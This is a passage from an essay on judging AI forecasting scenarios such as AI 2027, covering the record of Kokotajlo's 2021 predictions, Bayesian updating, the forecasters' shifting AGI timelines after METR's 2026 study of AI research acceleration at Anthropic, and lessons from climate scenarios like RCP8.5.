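| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

Getting over half right is impressive for a story that its author offered as only one way things might go. The share of correct guesses falls from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third, as expected if each year's guesses build on the last. The post's own total row gives 8 and 6 in the last two columns, which doesn't match its yearly figures.

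The marks depend partly on who is grading, though. The evaluation lists the prediction of no substantially bigger models in 2024 among the most impressive successes. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview with Kokotajlo, treats the same prediction as a miss because companies did train some bigger models. The evaluation also names fading hype in 2024 as one of the worst predictions, while a commenter thought it "completely on the money".

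Kokotajlo and Collier agree on the scenario's main successes. Kokotajlo foresaw that chatbots would follow text-predicting models, then models that write notes to themselves before answering, and then agents, with AI assistants taking off in 2026. He wrongly expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage in 2024. He also expected far more AI propaganda than there has been, and thought political and religious groups would split off into separate internets. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had reasoned his way to the order of events but "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years".

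Luck matters here because people heard about this scenario after it had done well. If 200 people had written five-year scenarios in 2021, each with a 2% chance of doing this well by luck, there would be a 98% chance that at least one did, and people would now be reading that one. With ten writers, the chance would be 18%. The true number was probably small, since detailed scenarios are rare, so this kind of luck is unlikely to explain the whole record. A new test of the same forecaster would address the problem better, and AI 2027 is one. Readers picked it out before anyone knew how it would do, so its results don't have this bias.

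Collier asked how much the older record should raise her confidence in AI 2027. Kokotajlo replied, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." AI 2027 covers fewer years, but more technological change would have to happen for it to be right, including AI automating its own development.

### What early hits are evidence for

Bayes' rule gives a more exact answer. Call the view behind AI 2027 "fast" and a rival view "slow", and let E be something that has happened. Then:

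P(fast|E) / P(slow|E) = [P(fast) / P(slow)] × [P(E|fast) / P(E|slow)]

A successful prediction therefore supports the fast view only to the extent that the event was less likely under the slow view than under the fast one. It doesn't matter how surprising the event would have been to someone with no view.

Suppose a reader starts 2025 with 30% confidence in the fast view and 70% in the slow one. Under the fast view, coding agents have a 95% chance of getting much better that year. Under the slow view, the chance is still 85%, because companies are spending heavily on the agents and the trend is clear. If the agents do get much better, the reader's confidence in the fast view should rise only from 30% to 32%. If the chance under the slow view had been 20%, the same event should have raised her confidence in the fast view to 67%.

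Five independent hits like the first would take her to 43%, but hits are usually related. Higher test scores, more useful agents and rising revenue all follow partly from the same improvement in the models, so counting them as three hits would exaggerate what she has learned.

The real disagreement is much like this example. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, people from their camp and the AI 2027 camp looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay that both camps signed, says that AI could match or beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. Kapoor and Narayanan don't think such scores mean AI can do the experts' jobs.

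Other sceptics placed the split at about the same point. Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, accepted the chapter on stumbling agents ("Let's give them this one") and found each later passage less likely than the one before. A sceptic replying to *Checking in on AI-2027* said that his expectations diverge from the story only at the start of 2027, when the story's AI can do AI research without people. The story also stops relying mainly on straight-line trends at that point.

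The same rule applies to wrong predictions. The SWE-bench prediction was too high, but this is little reason to prefer the slow view, because nearly everybody else's prediction was too high as well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of forecasters. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that those forecasters expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025, and that the best score was 81%.

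Some results did fit the fast view better than more ordinary expectations. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and that the two companies had already reached $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem was about 2054. In September 2026 AI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, and a computer checked the proof.

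These results count heavily against the view that AI would improve slowly. They count much less against Kapoor and Narayanan, who accepted that AI might soon do very well at problems with checkable answers. The revenue counts more against their view because it suggests that businesses are adopting AI quickly, though earning revenue is still far short of automating research. A reader has to ask which slow view she is comparing the scenario with, because a correct prediction can nearly refute one without weakening another.

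The most informative predictions have dates and are ones on which the two sides disagree. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), written by a sceptic, predicts that AI won't outperform most coders or AI researchers. It also predicts that by July 2027 AI won't be able to make a 2025-quality video game in a month, whereas AI 2027 depicts it doing so.

Suppose the reader, who now gives the fast view a 32% probability, thinks AI has a 50% chance of running AI research without people by the end of 2027 if the fast view is right and a 3% chance if the slow view is. If it happens, she should raise her probability for the fast view to 89%. If it doesn't, she should lower it to 20%, which is below where she started, because the one missed prediction about 2027 outweighs all the good results for 2025.

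### Right events on the wrong dates

A scenario can get the events right and the dates wrong. In his 2021 story, Kokotajlo put the American fight to keep advanced chips from China in 2024, but it began in 2022. A scenario can also be wrong about how something happens, even when the date is right. Kokotajlo correctly expected capable agents in 2025, but he thought companies would produce them by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. Instead, companies trained them on coding, mathematics and web research.

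Errors about which events happen and errors about when they happen need different corrections. If the events are right but late, a reader can keep the story and make its dates later, as Lifland and Kokotajlo do when they divide by the pace. If an event is wrong, changing the dates doesn't help. For example, if the Chinese government never merged its AI projects, the later chapters about a race with China would need rewriting. So it makes sense to grade which events happened separately from when they happened.

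It is hard to tell whether a prediction is late or wrong, since nearly any failed prediction might still come true next year. An author can settle this in advance by saying how late an event can be before it counts as a miss. AI 2027 allows for progress up to five times slower than in its story, which would stretch the nine months from the superhuman coder to superintelligence to 45. If the superhuman coder had arrived on schedule in March 2027, superintelligence in December 2030 would still have been within that range.

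Anyone who relies on an average pace also assumes that the parts of the scenario slow down together. In the February assessment, revenue was ahead of the scenario but AI's contribution to AI research was well behind, and the later chapters depend far more on the research than on the revenue. That one lagging measure therefore deserved more weight than the 65% average pace in judging whether 2027 would go as the scenario says. By November, Lifland and colleagues had concluded from a new METR estimate that AI's speed-up of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario.

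## How to judge large revisions by scenario authors

The forecasters had been moving their dates later until January, so being five months ahead of AI 2027 on one measure was a sharp change. Some readers take changes like these as proof that the forecasters are guessing, and others as a sign that they follow the evidence. To tell which is right, a reader needs the whole series of dates and some idea of how much a good forecaster's views should change.

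### The dates from 2018 to August 2026

The AI Futures Project has traced Kokotajlo's and Lifland's views back through old posts and survey answers. The table shows their median dates for AGI. The group now defines AGI as Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
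| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
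| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |

The oldest figures in the table are reconstructions. In 2018 Kokotajlo put the chance of machines matching human intelligence by 2040 at 30%, and in early 2020 he put it at 40%. Lifland later guessed that these answers implied medians of about 2070 and 2050, so the table shows a ten-point change in probability as a twenty-year change in the median. The November 2020 figure was a 50% chance of passing "the point of no return" by 2030, which need not happen in the same year as AGI.

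Kokotajlo's median fell to 2027 when he joined OpenAI in late 2022 and stayed there for two years. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because Lifland and Jurkovic had persuaded him that there was a large gap between doing well on tests and doing real work. That August he said he broadly agreed with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt (2025) explained in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been decent arguments for expecting time horizons to reach eight hours by then. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but time horizons were still well short of eight hours. Forecasters can therefore move their dates later while AI progress is speeding up, if they had expected it to speed up more.

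Lifland moved his forecast to 2050 after badly underestimating how fast AI would improve on two tests. He says he has forgotten exactly why he changed it twice in 2024, but he thinks spending time with people who had shorter timelines was part of the reason. His next two changes came from the model behind AI 2027, and he went back to 2033 partly because critics found errors in that model.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier, as the April row above shows (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited METR's revised measurements, results for three new models, and the rapid growth in sales of coding agents. They also gave a little weight to the views of researchers at AI companies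 who still expected automated research sooner than they did.

One of Kokotajlo's reasons was closer to an impression. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. On a steady trend, reaching the shorter horizon takes about 1.6 fewer doublings (log₂ 3). At his new estimate of four months per doubling, that accounts for about six months of the change.

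The August update moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030, both roughly half a year earlier than before. Some of that shift may come from the new condition that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, since excluding futures with a slowdown makes the median earlier.

### What the newspapers compared

In January 2026 several news outlets reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for AI destroying humanity. The *Guardian* headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". *Inc.* said he had predicted that AI would end humanity in 2027, but even in the race ending of AI 2027, that happens in 2030.

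The AI Futures Project lists three kinds of error in the coverage. The *Guardian*, *Inc.* and the *Daily Mirror* implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Mirror* compared the old modal year with the new model's output. The same four also attributed the date displayed on the model's website to Kokotajlo, but it came from Lifland's settings.

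The AGI forecasts show how much such mismatches matter. A forecast that gives only a year counts here as the middle of that year.

| Comparison | Old date | New date | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's old mode with Lifland's new median | 2027 | January 2035 | 7.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's old mode with his own new median | 2027 | December 2030 | 3.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's old median with his new one | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
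| Lifland's old median with his new one | 2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |

Only the last two rows describe a change of mind. The forecaster in the invented table near the start, with a mode of 2027 and a median of 2029, could prompt the same headlines without changing the forecast.

The website's date was also the model's result with every input set to its middle value, not the median of all the simulated dates, and the two can differ considerably. The authors concede that neither their new mode nor their old medians had been prominent. A note on the site did identify whose settings it showed, and they have since changed the default to Kokotajlo's. They wrote to all the publications, and the only one that replied denied that its article was wrong.

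However, both authors had moved their medians later by more than the nine months that had passed, so the delay was real, and a correct headline could have reported it.

### The November 2026 update

The largest revision began with a study of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to the end of October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

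METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) simplified this, reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's claim covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

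The estimate also depends on how METR analyses the tests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods, and 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR says that figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to tests than its rivals' are.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the change, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues estimated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's contribution. The calculation is roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, where 0.9 is the increase as a fraction of the old pace. The table repeats this calculation for other values.

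| Overall pace compared with the past | AI causes 50% of the increase | AI causes 80% of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 1.4 | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 2.9 | 1.95 | 2.52 |

Less than three months earlier, the group had published three versions of its model, one for each forecaster. Even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. The five-month lead over AI 2027 also depends on the 1.7 figure, and part of that lead may come from replacing the forecasters' estimates with METR's.

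All the post's authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even Kokotajlo gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. METR's study was the biggest single reason for the change, but the authors tried several methods.

| Method | When SAR arrives |
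|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

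The methods agree fairly well, but they mostly rely on data from one company, so an error in that data could shift all their results. The last method uses a model that had just failed badly, and the authors investigated but reached no firm conclusion about why. They also published quickly because of the urgency and warned that the post might contain errors, though they doubted these would change the main conclusions.

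Keeping only the simulations that match 1.7 also treats METR's estimate as exact. Suppose a forecaster's model gave a 4% chance of a speed-up that large, and she thinks METR's findings were ten times as likely if the speed-up was real as if it wasn't. If she fully trusted the model, she should now put the chance at 29% and still think the true figure is probably lower. She would have more reason to believe in the large speed-up if she had trusted the model less beforehand. If she had allowed a 30% chance that the model was wrong, and a 20% chance of such a speed-up in that case, she would have started at 8.8% and should now be at 49%.

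Readers can check little of the evidence themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could disclose the removal and the kinds of evidence removed. It added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

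### Replies to the update

Some people drew even more dramatic conclusions from METR's study. Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote the next day, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the study and saw only the public version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

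Others separated two conclusions that the forecasts combine: that AI may soon automate AI research, and that automated research may then lead quickly to superintelligence. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) revised his view of the first strongly and of the second only moderately. He now thinks better AI adds more research labour than he had realised. The extra labour has already made progress about twice as fast without being held back by a shortage of computing power, which he thinks rules out the strongest claims about such a shortage. It doesn't rule out a shortage slightly later, which he had always found more plausible.

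The economist Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but within weeks he had become uncomfortable with it. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that people with long timelines often accept that AI will automate AI research. They doubt that this will quickly produce AI that beats experts in every other field, where data may be hard to collect, and METR's study does not address that question.

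The forecast for TED-AI depends heavily on how soon it follows SAR. A forecaster who gives SAR a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 must think that, if SAR arrives in 2027, TED-AI has about a 71% chance of following by the end of that year. A reader who accepts the 70% but thinks TED-AI is only half as likely to follow that quickly should give TED-AI a 25% chance of arriving before 2028.

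Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out computing power for training as the main cause, but not computing power for experiments. When a company's researchers become more productive, it has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling that computing power relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast. If such a doubling happened, a factor of about 1.9 / 1.24, or 1.5, would be left for AI and everything else. But some of the extra spending would be a response to better AI, so the two causes are hard to separate.

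Tadepalli also disputes the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report, which reached a factor of 12 in October in informal emoji polls on Slack. He calculates that even a factor of 7 would mean the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. At OpenAI, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the latest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. He takes this to mean a speed-up of about 1.3. That figure leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, so it is probably too low for the total, but it makes 7 very hard to believe. METR had treated the polls as only loose evidence.

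Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to the trend itself. OpenAI and Google have published data on the length of real research tasks that AI completes inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if the real horizon were growing just as fast, it would lag by about 20 months at four months per doubling. But Naam also reports that from June to October OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts, which would delay the date much more.

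The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction but slightly too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the probability of SAR in 2027 a little below 50%. He asks why anyone needed METR's study to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress, and writes, "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago." He thinks people reacted too little before November, while Tadepalli thinks they reacted too much afterwards. Both can be right, and some theory helps to tell the two mistakes apart.

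### How far a probability should move

A forecaster's probability for a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2030, shouldn't drift in a direction she can predict. If she is at 30% and expects next month's news to leave her at 40% on average, she already has reason to say 40%. With p₀ for her probability now and p₁ for her probability after the news, the rule is:

E[p₁] = p₀

She can still think a rise likelier than a fall, provided that the fall would be larger, as Carlsmith could in 2021.

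The rule also limits how much her probability should move in total. In a 2021 paper, the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin suggested squaring each change and adding up the squares. Because the changes average zero, the expected square of a change equals the expected fall in p(1 − p), a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. By the time everyone knows whether the event has happened, no uncertainty remains. So:

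E[(p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + …] = p₀(1 − p₀)

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 40% chance of arriving by a deadline. A report next month is equally likely to raise her forecast to 60% or lower it to 20%, and she learns nothing more until the deadline, when the forecast becomes 100% or 0%. The first change is 0.2 in either direction, so its square is 0.04. The expected square of the last change is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 if she is at 60% and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 if she is at 20%, which average 0.20. The expected sum of the squared changes is therefore 0.24, which equals 0.4 × 0.6.

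People who overreact to news swing back and forth, so their totals are too high on average, while people who react too little have totals that are too low. The test needs many forecasts because a single total can be far from the average by chance. In the example, if the report is bad, the total is 0.08 if the milestone doesn't arrive and 0.68 if it does.

A simpler check works for one large revision. If a forecaster starts at 20%, the chance that she ever reaches 50% should be at most 20/50, or 40%. Once she reaches 50%, the event should go on to happen half the time, so if she had more than a 40% chance of getting there, the event would have been more than 20% likely from the start.

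### Why a median date can keep slipping

A median date can move predictably without breaking any of these rules. Suppose an event that hasn't happened yet always has a 10% chance of happening in the next year. The chance that it still hasn't happened after t years is 0.9ᵗ, which falls to 50% after ln(0.5) / ln(0.9), or about 6.6 years. If the event doesn't happen this year, the median will again be 6.6 years away next year. A forecaster could therefore be right to make her median date a year later every year, even for decades, as long as the event hasn't happened.

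Her probability for a fixed deadline updates correctly throughout. At the start, the chance that the event happens within ten years is 65.1%. If the first year passes without it, the chance falls to 61.3%, and if it happens that year, the chance rises to 100%. Weighted by their probabilities of 90% and 10%, these two values average to the original 65.1%.

Most forecasters think some years are more likely than others, so their medians slip by less. In the invented table near the start, the median is around the end of May 2029. If 2026 passes without the milestone and the forecaster learns nothing else, her median slips by five months, to around the end of October 2029.

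From February 2025 to January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years. The passage of time explains only part of that change. Even if he had assumed a constant chance each year, his median would have moved by only eleven months, so he must also have changed his mind about the technology. A forecaster can also change their mind without moving their median. Kokotajlo kept his at 2027 through 2023 and 2024, which suggests that he saw enough progress to offset the time that had passed.

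### Testing the forecasters' record

A fair comparison needs the same milestone and the same statistic, and the published updates make this needlessly hard by emphasizing different milestones. The August update emphasized the Automated Coder, for which Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, while the November update emphasized SAR, which he and the others expected in 2027. His median for SAR had moved at least a year earlier, from the end of 2028, but someone comparing the two emphasized dates would think his forecast had barely changed.

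Lifland made a larger revision. In August, his median for the Automated Coder was January 2030 and his 10% date was June 2027, so he probably gave it about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. In November he thought SAR more likely than not in 2027, and a company with AI that can replace its researchers would almost certainly have AI that can replace its programmers. His chance for the Automated Coder by the end of 2027 therefore rose from about 20% to at least 50%. A good forecaster in his position would have had at most a 40% chance of ever making that revision, and he made it in three months. This is surprising but only weak evidence against his forecasting, and because all the forecasters were reacting to the same study, their revisions count as a single surprise.

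Changes that look huge in years can be modest in probability. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo gave the Automated Coder a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030. That made its arrival by late 2029 almost 90% likely, up from 50% in his January forecast. A probability that starts at 50% has up to a 56% chance of rising that far.

His longer record allows a rough version of the same test. In November 2020 he gave a 50% chance to the point of no return by 2030, and in January 2026 he gave a 50% chance to AGI by December 2030, so he was almost back where he began. Suppose that in between, when his median was 2027, he rose to 75%, and that he has since gone from 50% to 90%. The squares of those three changes add up to 0.285, and he should expect another 0.09 before the event is settled. The total is 0.375, compared with the 0.25 expected when he started. He has moved somewhat more than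 an ideal forecaster would on average, but this is one event, and the 75% and 90% are guesses.

The direction of the changes suggests reacting too slowly instead. Including November 2026, Kokotajlo's median changed eleven times. It moved earlier four times, then later four times, then earlier three times, so it reversed direction only twice. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, there would be about a 5% chance of so few reversals. For Lifland the chance is about 9%. Mowshowitz's complaint that people were late to update fits this pattern.

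The pattern is still weak evidence. Some of the later dates in 2025 reflect the passing of time, and two entries a few months apart may record the same change of mind. Even an ideal forecaster's dates tend to drift towards the truth, because in a world where AGI comes early, most of the news points to an early arrival, though nobody could have known beforehand that it would.

The forecasters are good at naming their evidence, particularly since 2025. The April 2026 update gives numbers for most of its changes, so a reader who rejects a change can undo it. The November update also names its evidence, but a reader has to trust METR about the removed material in its main source.

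Kokotajlo and Lifland have also moved their dates in both directions, and said in advance that they would. In 2025 they moved to later dates, which brought them mocking headlines and weakened the case for the urgent action they want. This suggests that they weren't simply choosing whatever date helped their cause. Tadepalli calls people's reactions to METR's study "suspiciously asymmetric". That may be true of the wider community, but it doesn't fit Kokotajlo's and Lifland's records before November. A good test would be whether they move their dates later again if Naam's slower trend continues.

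### Surveys and Metaculus

Group forecasts have also moved a long way. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare two large surveys of AI researchers, from 2022 and 2023. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. On Metaculus, estimates for AGI went from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025.

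It is fairer to compare a revision with the time that remained in the original forecast than to look only at the number of years it moved. One survey's forecast moved by thirteen years and Kokotajlo's by two and a half, but the surveyed researchers had originally expected a much longer wait.

| Forecast | Wait before | Wait after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers on machines better at every task, 2022 to 2023 | 38 years | 24 years | −37% |
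| Researchers on full automation of labour, 2022 to 2023 | 142 years | 93 years | −35% |
| Kokotajlo on AGI, February 2025 to January 2026 | 3.4 years | 4.9 years | +44% |
| Kokotajlo on AGI, January to April 2026 | 4.9 years | 3.2 years | −35% |

By this measure, Kokotajlo's shifts in each of these periods were about as large as the researchers', though he made his second in three months. A survey's median can also move without anyone changing their mind, because different people may answer each time.

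The researchers' answers don't look firmly held. The two 2023 medians are 69 years apart, which is hard to explain, since machines that do every task better than people could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues add that wording a question about the same milestone differently can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. If the questions stayed the same from one survey to the next, wording can't explain the 13-year shift, but the answers' sensitivity to wording does make 2047 an unreliable date.

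Sarma and colleagues think the general move to earlier dates is a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. But the people using these methods all saw ChatGPT and the systems that followed, so the three results are less independent than they seem. The move is better evidence that most forecasters had underestimated AI than that any particular new date is right.

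### Were the stated ranges too narrow?

A critic can accept all this and still say that the swings show false confidence. The spread of a forecast should cover what the forecaster may learn as well as what she will still not know. If what she learns in three months astonishes her, the spread was probably too narrow. The August update said its authors felt "somewhat more confident" because three methods had given Kokotajlo similar dates. By November, something had apparently happened that was less than 4% likely under the boldest version of their model.

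We should expect some surprises from a model that makes many predictions. If twenty independent predictions each have a 4% chance of being this far off, there is a 56% chance that at least one will be. But that is a weak defence here, because the surprise concerns how quickly AI accelerates AI research, which the model was built to predict.

A better reply is that the 4% came from the model, and the forecasters' own ranges for dates were wider. In August, Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. A November forecast of 2027 for an even harder milestone is near the bottom of that range but not outside it. A range for a date is also a claim about when the event will happen, and the Automated Coder hasn't arrived yet, so nobody can say that any of these ranges missed.

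The reply works less well for Kokotajlo, whose range spanned only a little over three years, from January 2027 to April 2030. His median for AGI had moved by two and a half years in 2025 and most of the way back by April 2026. AGI is a later milestone and deserves a wider range, but his range still leaves little room for another shift of that size.

The forecasters had also allowed more for surprises that would push their dates later than for ones that would pull them earlier. In August Lifland put his date later than his model's to allow for undiscovered flaws. Halstead cut the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its chance by 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Both adjustments were sensible after the errors in the April 2025 model, which had made its dates too early. But the next surprise pointed to earlier dates. An unknown flaw can make a model's dates too late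 as easily as too early, so a reader who distrusts the model should move some probability in both directions.

Forecasters could settle much of this argument before AGI arrives. Each quarter, they could publish 80% ranges for four quantities that they would know by the next quarter, such as METR's next time horizon or the speed-up from AI. After ten quarters there would be forty ranges, and about 32 should contain the right answer. If only 24 did, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation, unless one or two shared surprises had caused most of the misses.

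## Acting on a scenario whose probability is disputed

Collecting forty ranges at four a quarter would take two and a half years. Governments, companies and people choosing careers have to act sooner, so they need a way to use a scenario while forecasters still disagree about its probability. Climate scientists have argued about how to do this since at least 2001, and one of their scenarios shows what can happen when a scenario has no stated probability.

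### The argument in climate science

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. Its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* gave none of them a likelihood. Part of the uncertainty came from whatever the models left out for lack of knowledge, and the report said that this part could not be quantified even in principle.

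The following May, the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is (*What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, 2001). In July, Grubler and Nakicenovic answered in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that scientists should research all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is likeliest. Nakicenovic had led the work on the IPCC's scenarios.

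*Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) describes the arguments for and against assigning probabilities to scenarios. Supporters say that good decisions depend on probabilities, and that politicians will invent their own if experts don't provide any. Opponents say that experts' numbers may describe the world badly, and that politicians tend to believe the ones that suit their values. Population, growth and technology also depend on each other, which makes it hard to combine separate estimates into the probability of a whole scenario.

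Schneider's side had an example two weeks after Grubler and Nakicenovic's article. Climate modellers who needed a probability distribution for future warming treated 35 of the IPCC's scenarios as equally likely, because the IPCC hadn't ranked them. With that method, if the IPCC's teams had written ten more coal-heavy scenarios, the predicted warming would have been greater even though nothing in the world had changed.

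The Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods to its 2025 AI scenarios but decided against it so that policymakers would take each one seriously. Its team started with the 512 possible combinations of answers to nine yes-or-no questions, then narrowed them down. They dropped any future in which anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policy. That is a sensible way to choose what to plan for, but a reader who estimates the chance of misuse by counting the remaining scenarios will overestimate it.

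### How a worst case became "business as usual"

The best-known climate scenario of the past 15 years is RCP8.5, in which the world warms by nearly 5°C by 2100. *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019) traces how people came to misread it. Climate modellers needed new emissions scenarios by 2010, before energy researchers could finish a full set, so they used four temporary ones. RCP8.5 had the highest emissions of the four, and more than 90% of the published scenarios without climate policy had lower emissions.

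RCP8.5 was the only one of the four scenarios that assumed no climate policy, so researchers who wanted to show what would happen without action had no other scenario to use. The paper that introduced it, by Keywan Riahi and colleagues, called it "a high-emission business as usual scenario". Hundreds of later papers dropped "high-emission" and called it just "business as usual". Riahi told Hausfather he wished he had been clearer.

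The criticism grew from about 2017. RCP8.5 and its successor require the world to use about 6.5 times as much coal in 2100 as it did in 2019. According to Skeptical Science, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world has enough recoverable coal. In 2022 the IPCC wrote that such scenarios should not be presented as "business as usual", in a passage quoted in Climate Matters' *RCP-8.5*. Hausfather, who has defended other uses of the scenario, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the complaint about the label was "a reasonable criticism".

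A worst-case scenario can still be useful, for example because strong warming is easier to tell apart from natural variation in a climate model. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) also reports the argument that RCP8.5 had so far matched total emissions better than the other scenarios, and so suited planning up to mid-century. Neither use requires the scenario's emissions in 2100 to be likely.

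RCP8.5's creators had written that "no likelihood or preference is attached" to any of the four scenarios. Readers assigned it a likelihood anyway, much as they took the year in AI 2027's title for a forecast. A rough probability might have helped, but experts disagreed about the number. Hausfather cites a survey in which energy experts gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance among futures without climate policy, and a study that gave the world a 35% chance of exceeding it. Even so, a range of 5% to 35% would have shown readers that RCP8.5 was not the expected outcome.

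The scenarios for the IPCC's next assessment come with a partial judgment of likelihood. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, still decline to give probabilities, because the necessary judgments are not widely shared. But they designed the top scenario to be "as high as plausible" and expect it to be less likely than those in the middle. They also state that their scenarios assume climate change does no damage to the societies producing the emissions, an assumption that matters most in the hottest scenario.

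### Regret and the break-even probability

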